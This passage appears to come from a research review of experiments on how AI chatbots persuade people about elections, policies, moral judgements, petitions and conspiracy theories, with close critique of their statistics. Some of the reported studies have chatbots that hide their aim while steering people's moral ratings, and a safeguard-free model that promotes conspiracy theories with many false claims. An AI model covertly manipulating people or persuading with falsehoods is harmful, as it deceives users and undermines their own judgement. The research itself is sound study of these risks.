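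A smaller American experiment, with about 500 participants, produced much larger changes on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group. Among strong supporters, the chatbot lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people in between, the gap between those who heard arguments for a yes vote and those who heard arguments for a no vote was 22.7 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but the first estimate is imprecise (95% interval 6.0 to 23.7) because there were only 99 strong opponents.

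In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the researchers also instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the rival chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because the researchers assigned these instructions at random, this is stronger evidence that facts matter than a correlation between claims and effects would be. But it doesn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of other things that change when a chatbot argues without them, such as how specific or competent it seems.

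Lin and colleagues also report that Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking with a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. They attribute this to the chatbot. But the figure is a raw before-and-after change among people chosen for their high starting scores, which would tend to fall anyway through regression to the mean.

The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of both the American-Canadian-Polish experiments and the 2025 British ones, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched. That matches the gaps in stated votes between people given rival chatbots, which ranged from about 6 to 10 percentage points for the Canadian election and the first round of the Polish one. In the United States the gaps were 3.1 points for a Harris vote and 2.2 for a Trump vote. The Canadian gains were smaller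 when measured against people's own earlier answers. Mark Carney gained 5.0 points among people whose chatbot supported him, and Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2 among those whose chatbot supported him and was free to use facts.

About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, but the method behind this figure needs some explanation. The researchers did not simply compare the two groups again, because a small remaining difference would have been hard to detect. They used this equation:

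$$\text{change at follow-up} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{immediate change} + b_2 \times \text{earlier opinion}$$

Both changes are measured from the opinion before the conversation, and b<sub>1</sub> is the share of the immediate change that lasts. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, the method recovered the true share and detected persistence more often than a comparison of groups did. However, the simulations assumed that the chatbot caused all of a person's immediate change. Real changes also include random variation, which would lower the estimate, and changes of mind with other causes, which could raise it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people's changes partly lasted than that a third of the difference between the groups lasted.

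### AI against skilled human persuaders

Neither set of experiments shows whether 10 points is a large effect for a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by assigning people to talk with either an AI or a human persuader about one of ten British policies. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive AI models had the instructions that had worked best in 2025, which were to use facts. The control group talked with ChatGPT about a non-political subject.

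The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in most cases, relevant skill. The researchers selected the best laypeople through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Each group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

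| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

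In a pooled analysis of the first two studies, which covers all the groups except the canvassers, the AI's estimated effect was 13.9 points, and its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI's average. The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

Part of the AI's advantage came from people who initially opposed the policy. Of these, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

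Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own earlier conversations, along with the change in opinion each had produced. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

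Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length did close the gap. The estimated difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. People talked with the limited AI for as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations don't explain its smaller effect.

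The limits that slowed the AI reduced the number of claims it made, but also the amount of text and perhaps the impression of effortless knowledge, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects (on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20). The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But the number of claims does not fully explain persuasion, because the slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, and was no more persuasive than they were.

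Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might persuade people more. Each claim could add a little, a longer list could be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people could treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The third is a mental shortcut of the kind Chaiken described, so people could be persuaded by factual claims without having weighed them.

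The researchers also tested whether the advantage extended to charitable donations. People talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

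The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is some of the better evidence that opinions really changed. People who merely gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted would have little reason to repeat it months later. This reasoning doesn't apply to the other 11 points, which may have been persuasion that wore off, or may partly have been something else from the start, such as answers given to please the researchers.

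### Why an earlier average showed no difference

These results seem to conflict with a recent meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, even the upper limit is only about 2.7 points, whereas the AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points in 2026.

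An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang likewise found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* The meta-analysis covered 121 experiments, including some with AI newscasters.

Much of the conflict probably comes from what the experiments compared. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message by an AI or a human. A person writing such a message can take as long as they like, so an AI's speed gives it no advantage. In a live chat, the human has to type while the other person waits. The near-tie between AI and lay writers in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, therefore fits well with the tie found in 2026 once the AI had to write at human speed and length.

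The models were also older, since five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Two comparisons measured perceived message effectiveness instead of attitudes.

The meta-analysis offers only weak support for these explanations. Its results varied a good deal more than chance would produce, but the researchers found no significant difference by model, format or topic when they examined each alone. When they examined all three together, conversations were 0.49 standard deviations more persuasive than single messages. That analysis estimated five differences from 12 results, and it also estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a reason to doubt it. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may reflect chance patterns in the data.

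Conversation alone doesn't give an AI the advantage either. Almost half of the participants in the meta-analysis were in two comparisons that used political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fairly recent model at the time, and the overall average was still close to zero. Instructions and post-training probably matter too. The 2025 experiments varied both at random, and each could change an AI's effect by 2 or 3 points.

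### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment can show that the conversations changed people's average answers, but not who would choose to have one. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in real political settings. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), a referee says that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction or cynicism could weaken the effect elsewhere. Another referee questions how meaningful it is for a committed voter to move from 100 to 98.

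In all three sets of experiments, the researchers also told the chatbot which side to take. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such instructions, and asking it a political question could have a smaller effect, or one that depends on how the user phrases the question. In an election campaign, people might hear from chatbots on both sides. In the candidate experiments, rival chatbots moved people in opposite directions, but each participant talked with only one, so it isn't clear whether the effects would cancel out.

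The number of people who talk to a chatbot matters at least as much for public opinion as the size of the effect on each person. If one voter in twenty had a conversation that moved their opinion by 10 points, average opinion across all voters would move by half a point. If only a seventh of that remained some months later, as in the 2026 follow-up, the lasting change would be about 0.07 points. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but these experiments measured the effect of a single conversation.

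## Experiments on moral judgement

People have barely thought about many of the policies in the political experiments. Judgements of right and wrong might be harder to change, because people often see them as part of who they are. Teng and colleagues tested this with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Their experiment is small, but it measured moral judgements, liking and perceived convincingness in the same people.

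In each of eight rounds, participants read about a mild wrong, such as a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful, or a teammate passing the ball only to close friends. They rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, gave both ratings again and then rated the chatbot. Participants spoke aloud in Chinese, which the experimenter could not understand, and the chatbot answered in text.

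In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the wrong and tried to change the rating. Its instructions were to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, to pick a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5, and never to reveal its aim. It could bring up foreseeable harm or a neglected duty to make someone stricter, and motives or the pressure of the situation to make someone more lenient. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about everyday topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, so participants rated a wrong twice without discussing it in between.

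| Rounds | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The table gives average immorality ratings for the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions and answered again two weeks later. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the immediate changes were about 16 points towards strictness and 5 towards leniency, both statistically significant. Among all 47 people who returned, the shift towards leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 on the original scale.

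The effect on punishment was weaker. An overall measure showed a small shift in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation and none two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues analysed the two directions separately, the only significant change was a rise from 3.23 to 4.25 two weeks after the chatbot argued for strictness. They suggest that judgements of wrongness moved more because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only those.

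### Regression to the mean

The chatbot nearly always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also the direction in which regression to the mean would move them. Someone who gives a wrong a 3 may usually think of it as a 4 and happen to feel forgiving that day. Asked again, they are more likely to go up than down. If ratings have the same average and spread both times, then

$$\text{expected later rating} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{first rating} - \text{average})$$

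where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The lower the correlation, the further people move towards the average.

When people make the same moral judgements twice, the correlation between their ratings can be fairly low. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, then judged them again about a week later. The correlation averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

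Initial ratings in the Hong Kong experiment averaged 6.06. If the correlation between initial and later ratings was 0.66, regression to the mean alone would raise ratings that started at 3.19 to 4.17 and lower ratings that started at 7.49 to 7.01. The actual averages after two weeks were 4.67 and 6.97, so regression would explain about two-thirds of the rise and over nine-tenths of the fall. The correlation for milder wrongs could be higher or lower. Over five minutes it is almost certainly higher, because people remember the rating they just gave, so the immediate changes are less likely to be due to regression.

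The steady average in the control rounds doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Those rounds included both high and low first ratings, so rises and falls could have cancelled out.

The paper's main measure, a *persuasion index*, has the same weakness. In the persuasion rounds, the index is the change in the chatbot's intended direction divided by the first rating. In the control rounds, it is the later rating minus the first, divided by the first. A fall from 8 to 7 therefore counts as +0.125 after a conversation meant to lower the rating, but −0.125 after a control conversation. Someone could rate four wrongs 3, 8, 8 and 8, and later rate them 4, 7, 7 and 7, without being persuaded.

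| Scored as | Rise from 3 to 4 | Each fall from 8 to 7 | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +0.33 | +0.125 | +0.18 |
| Control | +0.33 | −0.125 | −0.01 |

The same answers produce a large apparent effect in one row and almost none in the other. The averages in the experiment were 0.087 and −0.020, so regression alone could produce such a difference. Scoring the control ratings by the same rule as the others would have removed the problem.

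Teng and colleagues partly addressed regression to the mean in a supplementary check. They split the control ratings into those starting above 5 and those starting below, and compared each set with the persuasion ratings that started on the same side. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed in the persuasion rounds but not detectably in the matching control rounds (p = 0.008 for strictness and 0.045 for leniency). This is good evidence that the immediate shift towards strictness was more than regression, and weaker evidence that the shift towards leniency was.

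The check can't show that the chatbot's arguments caused the shifts. In the persuasion rounds, people had just spent five minutes thinking about the case, while in the control rounds they had talked about something else and could easily repeat their first answer. Thinking a case over might moderate extreme ratings whichever side the chatbot takes. Separating these explanations would require choosing the chatbot's side at random for every rating, but it was random only for ratings of exactly 5.

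The check gives less support to the two-week results. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed about the same. The difference between them therefore shrank, although Teng and colleagues took the result as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. The paper doesn't report how matched ratings changed from before the conversation to two weeks after it, which would be a more useful comparison.

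Teng and colleagues also conclude that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. They base this on a rise in Cohen's d, which here means the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. But the printed values of d don't fit the other statistics. For the persuasion index straight after the conversation, the paper gives a d of 0.181 and t(50) = 3.514. In a comparison within the same people, d is t divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 0.49 for 51 people. For the shift towards strictness, the printed d of 1.576 would imply a far smaller p-value than the 0.001 in the paper.

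Most of the values printed as d would make sense as standard deviations of the changes, reported by mistake. If so, d for the shift towards strictness was 0.79 straight after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later, and d for the shift towards leniency was 0.54 and then 0.51. Even so, the average ratings moved a little further over the two weeks, but not significantly.

### What similar ratings of the chatbots show

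Participants gave the persuasive and neutral chatbots similar scores for liking (t = 1.586, p = 0.119) and for convincingness (t = −0.789, p = 0.434). Teng and colleagues describe the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing and infer that participants were unaware of being influenced, but the results don't establish either claim.

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable one. With 53 people, a t of 1.586 corresponds to a difference in liking of about 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.49. If a positive value means that people preferred the persuasive chatbot, they may have liked it slightly less than the neutral one or up to about half a standard deviation more. The difference in convincingness is about −0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.16.

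To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference they would still consider unimportant. If they choose 0.2 standard deviations, the usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Neither rating passes, because the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.45 for liking and from about −0.34 to 0.12 for convincingness. An ordinary test would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. With 53 people, the difference would have to be nearly 0.4 for the same chance of detection.

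Even a precise tie would be hard to interpret, because it isn't clear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats and dogs. The neutral chatbot had no case to argue, so participants may have rated how natural or knowledgeable it seemed. With the persuasive chatbot, they may also have rated its arguments. Similar liking scores would be unsurprising, because both chatbots had instructions to be empathetic, respectful and concise.

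Comparing average scores also can't show whether the people who liked the chatbot more changed their judgements more. Teng and colleagues don't report the correlation between ratings and opinion change, although they could have calculated it from their 212 persuasive conversations. Similar scores don't show whether people noticed that the chatbot was steering them, since someone can notice this and still enjoy the conversation. Researchers would have to ask participants directly.

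### Choosing the direction of persuasion at random

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the regression problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots with opposing principles. One version of GPT-4o argued from deontology, which holds that some moral rules apply whatever the consequences. The other argued from utilitarianism, which favours whatever does the most good overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

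The researchers measured the two principles separately with a method called process dissociation. In some of its dilemmas, harming someone leads to the better outcome, so the principles conflict. In others it leads to a worse outcome and both principles forbid it. The standard formulas are

$$U = P(\text{reject harm} \mid \text{both forbid it}) - P(\text{reject harm} \mid \text{principles conflict})$$

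$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject harm} \mid \text{principles conflict})}{1 - U}$$

where *U* is the utilitarian score and *D* the deontological one. Someone who rejects harm in 90% of the cases where both principles forbid it and in 50% of the cases where they conflict has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. People can therefore score high on both.

The two groups started with nearly equal scores. After the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on *U*. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, because it would affect both groups alike. Extra thinking can't easily explain them either, since both groups discussed the same dilemmas. Each chatbot seems to have strengthened its own principle without weakening the other, but this is less certain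 because there was no neutral conversation for comparison.

Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk by about 40% and 25%, to 0.53 and 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. They take the remaining effect as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's principles. But all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may instead have remembered their previous answers.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to the Hong Kong one, in which ChatGPT always argued against a participant's first answer. The 130 participants, who were students or people aged 65 or over, judged whether to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a trolley or by pushing a man off a footbridge. After reading the counterarguments, 32% reversed their judgement about the trolley and 37% reversed their judgement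 about the footbridge.

No control group answered twice without seeing counterarguments. In the stability study, only 14% of participants crossed the midpoint without persuasion, which suggests that the counterarguments had some effect, but that study used a different scale and a longer delay. People with low confidence in their first answer were more likely to reverse their judgement, while general trust in AI didn't predict reversals. Unsure people might be easier to persuade, but they are also more likely to change an answer for no particular reason.

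### Trusted advisers and good reasons

Trust also mattered little in three British experiments on everyday moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 he was promised or to someone online for $300. An AI had written a few sentences of advice in favour of the selfish choice and a few in favour of the altruistic one.

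In the first experiment, 189 people read this advice under the name of either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which choice the advice favoured. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but the name made no detectable difference to persuasion. This doesn't show that the two were equally persuasive. The estimated difference was about 2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −13 to 9.

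The second experiment, with 490 people, is more informative. Participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. It gave some of them sensible replies and others useless ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the sensible version at 38 and the useless version at −33. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same prewritten advice about the original dilemma.

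Selfish and altruistic advice moved people about 24 points apart when it came from the sensible version and 29 points apart when it came from the useless one. The difference between the versions was not significant, and its 95% interval includes an advantage of at most about 5 points for the sensible version. A very poor opinion of the chatbot therefore did little, if anything, to reduce the influence of its next piece of reasonable-sounding advice.

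Landes and colleagues found that people rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, yet their answers changed more after selfish advice, by an average of 22 points compared with 15 (counting movement in either direction). People may have given lower ratings partly because they disapproved of selfishness. Their initial answers also tended to be on the altruistic side, which left more room to move towards the selfish one.

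The third experiment tested whether people respond to the reasons in the advice. All 663 participants received a selfish recommendation. Some also got good reasons, others a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and others nonsense about laptops with feelings and fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points in the selfish direction, and good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. Nonsense moved answers 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly defer to a recommendation if the advice seems good enough, without being persuaded by its reasons.

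The evidence that people deferred to the advice is weaker than the evidence that trust was unimportant. The published figures imply that advice with good reasons moved answers by about 10 points, compared with 6.9 points for a recommendation alone. By a rough calculation, the reasons could have added anything from nothing to about 7 points, and the upper figure would double the effect of the recommendation. Also, no group reconsidered the dilemma without a recommendation, so some of the 6.9 points may have come from thinking again.

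Participants rated AdviceAI highest when it gave good reasons, lower when it gave none and lowest when it gave nonsense. They gave the lowest rating to the advice that backfired, but it remains uncertain whether good reasons deserved a higher rating than none.

Other studies also suggest that distrusting an AI does little to protect people from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 participants in 12 countries, reports that people generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in four studies. In the fourth, people who considered the advice helpful were more likely to revise a decision they had already made. People's opinions of the advice may therefore predict its influence better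 than their trust in the adviser does, but people could also call advice helpful because they have just decided to follow it.

### Where moral and policy findings agree

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that their chatbots' influence on people's moral principles carried over to their evaluations of social and political policies. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested chatbots that applied a value directly to a policy question. They assigned Americans to a chatbot that argued for more defence spending, one that argued for less, or one that discussed the subject neutrally. Both persuasive chatbots had instructions to appeal to careful use of public money.

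The 336 people included in the results rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation. The average rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that argued for more spending, and fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for less and by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the results for the chatbot that argued for more spending differed significantly from those for the neutral one. The difference was 0.43, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. Wise and colleagues excluded another 178 recruits for reasons such as connection failures, too few messages or an unfinished survey. If some people left because a chatbot annoyed them, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

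Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move further from a chatbot's position when it challenges their values. Comparison with the neutral group shows little sign of this. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their preferred spending after the chatbot argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation. Among liberals, 7 of 62 lowered theirs after the chatbot argued for an increase, compared with 9 of 68 after a neutral conversation. The paper reports that 32 of the 62 liberals backfired, which is the same as the number who left their answer unchanged.

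In both the moral and the policy experiments, a short exchange with an AI could shift average answers in the direction the AI argued for. The effect sizes are hard to compare because the scales and comparison groups differ, but the moral results don't suggest that judgements of right and wrong are much harder to shift than policy opinions. In the better-controlled studies that followed people up, the effects had shrunk after two weeks for moral principles and after a month or more for policies. When people read the same text, or texts of similar length, it made little detectable difference whether it came from an AI or a person.

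The findings on the role of reasons are less consistent. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, telling chatbots to avoid facts cut their persuasive effect by more than half, whereas good reasons added little or no detectable effect to advice about selling a laptop. This may be because voters can learn something new about a candidate, while anyone selling a laptop already knows that $300 is more than $200. If so, asking people how much they learned could be a useful guide to persuasion on unfamiliar policies but a poor one for everyday moral choices.

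## Whether ratings given after a conversation track opinion change

If chatbots change people's minds about policies by telling them something new, people's reports of how much they learned should track persuasion, but other ratings might not. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot and find its arguments strong but still distrust it, so it helps to distinguish liking, argument strength, learning and trust. In the experiments that measured both ratings and persuasion, self-reported learning tracked attitude change best, but only when researchers compared chatbots that argued for the same side.

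### Slower and shorter replies

In the experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their conversation partner on seven questions. Limiting the AI to human writing speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and lowered most of these ratings.

| Rating (0–100) | Change with slower, shorter replies |
|---|---|
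| Strength of the partner's arguments | −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| Human-likeness | +7.5 |

The researchers had predicted that the limits would mainly lower the two ratings about information, because they think AI persuades by making many claims. The results fit that prediction, but participants also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, perhaps because they had to wait about 90 seconds for each short reply.

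Human-likeness ratings didn't track persuasion in this experiment, since they rose while persuasion fell. The experiment can't show how closely the other ratings track persuasion, because it compared only two versions of the AI. With two versions, any rating that moves in the same direction as persuasion looks like a perfect predictor.

Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but this rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a learning rating could track persuasion well even when much of the information was wrong.

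### Petitions and donations

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give better evidence on learning, because they compared many versions of a chatbot at once. Across two studies, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI either discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, or tried to get them to sign one of several real petitions, about issues such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

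The first study, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The AI gave information about the petition's subject, gave information about the organisation behind it, or followed one of 200 persuasion prompts, chosen at random. Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organisation by 4.9% of the participant's bonus, or about 8 pence. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis. At the end, participants who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity.

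The second study, in March 2026, had 9,950 responses and compared eight strategies. One gave facts about the issue. Others stirred emotions, helped participants plan when and how to act, or led them through a series of growing commitments. A combined strategy let the AI choose among these techniques. Signing rose by 19.7 points on average, and participants were 6.1 points more likely to donate 25 pence to the organisation. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

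The table shows how closely average learning ratings and persuasive effects corresponded across conditions. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published correlations.

| Correlation across conditions | First study (15 conditions) | Second study (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and effect on petition support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
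| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |

The standard method for these intervals converts each correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, *z* is also about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.289. The range within 1.96 standard errors of *z* is −0.516 to 0.616, which converts back to correlations of −0.47 to 0.55.

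These limits allow very different conclusions. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot, picks the one with the larger effect on attitudes and hopes that it will also collect more signatures. If both kinds of effect are roughly normally distributed across versions, the chance that it does is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.05 gives 52%, barely better than a coin toss. At the ends of the interval, the chance would be 34% or 69%. By the same formula, choosing the version with the higher learning rating would identify the one with the larger effect on attitudes about 84% of the time at a correlation of 0.87. O'Keefe's 58% for health messages corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

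Random error in the estimated effects also weakens correlations, though probably not by much here. In the second study, a test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would produce about 7. By a rough calculation, 70% of the variation between strategies was therefore real, and the other 30% would weaken a correlation by about a sixth. Error in the attitude effects would weaken it a little further.

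Learning ratings tracked attitudes more closely than they tracked petition signing. In the first study, the intervals for the two correlations don't overlap, and a preregistered analysis in the second study found the same pattern. But the 15 chatbots behind the correlation of 0.87 were not independent, because they shared five models and three kinds of instruction, two of which told the AI to give information. Information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. Learning ratings may therefore have mostly separated fact-heavy chatbots from the rest, which a developer could do by reading the instructions.

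The ratings and the opinions came from the same participants. If one condition happened to include more receptive people, it would score higher on both, which could slightly inflate the correlation.

The strategies differed much more in their effects on attitudes than in their effects on signing. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes. It was the worst for collecting signatures, but it still increased signing by 16.2 points. So a low learning rating wouldn't indicate that a chatbot has little influence on what people do.

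More specific ratings might predict actions better. Participants in the second study also rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as having an emotional response or forming a concrete plan. The combined strategy scored highly on nearly all of these ratings and had the largest effect on signing. This is only weak evidence, because it concerns one strategy out of eight.

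### Higher ratings without more persuasion

Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overestimate how much it persuades people. Ratings could still rank chatbots correctly if they overestimated every chatbot by about the same amount. But the ranking can be wrong if something raises one chatbot's ratings without making it more persuasive.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more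 highly, even though the two changes in belief did not differ significantly in size.

| Rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

All of these differences except the one for bias were statistically significant. A second study, with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, produced similar ratings and again found no significant difference in persuasion. When the two studies were combined, the chatbot that promoted the theory was about a third of a point more persuasive, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 2. The higher ratings therefore came with little or no extra persuasion. In the first study, the chatbot that argued against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points,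 compared with 7% for the one that promoted it.

The chatbot with the better ratings was also less accurate. In the first study, about 27% of the claims that supported its position were clearly false, compared with 12% for the chatbot that argued against the theory. One sentence in the paper, about all four studies combined, reports higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. This contradicts the abstract, the discussion and the detailed results, so it is probably a labelling mistake.

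Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against the theory also challenged their judgement, while one that argued for it affirmed their judgement. The case for a conspiracy theory may also seem more novel because it violates expectations. If these explanations are right, the ratings partly reflected which side the chatbot took. This could explain why learning tracked persuasion closely in the petition experiments, where every persuasive chatbot argued for the petition, but not here. Comparing the ratings of chatbots that argue for opposite sides would be especially risky.

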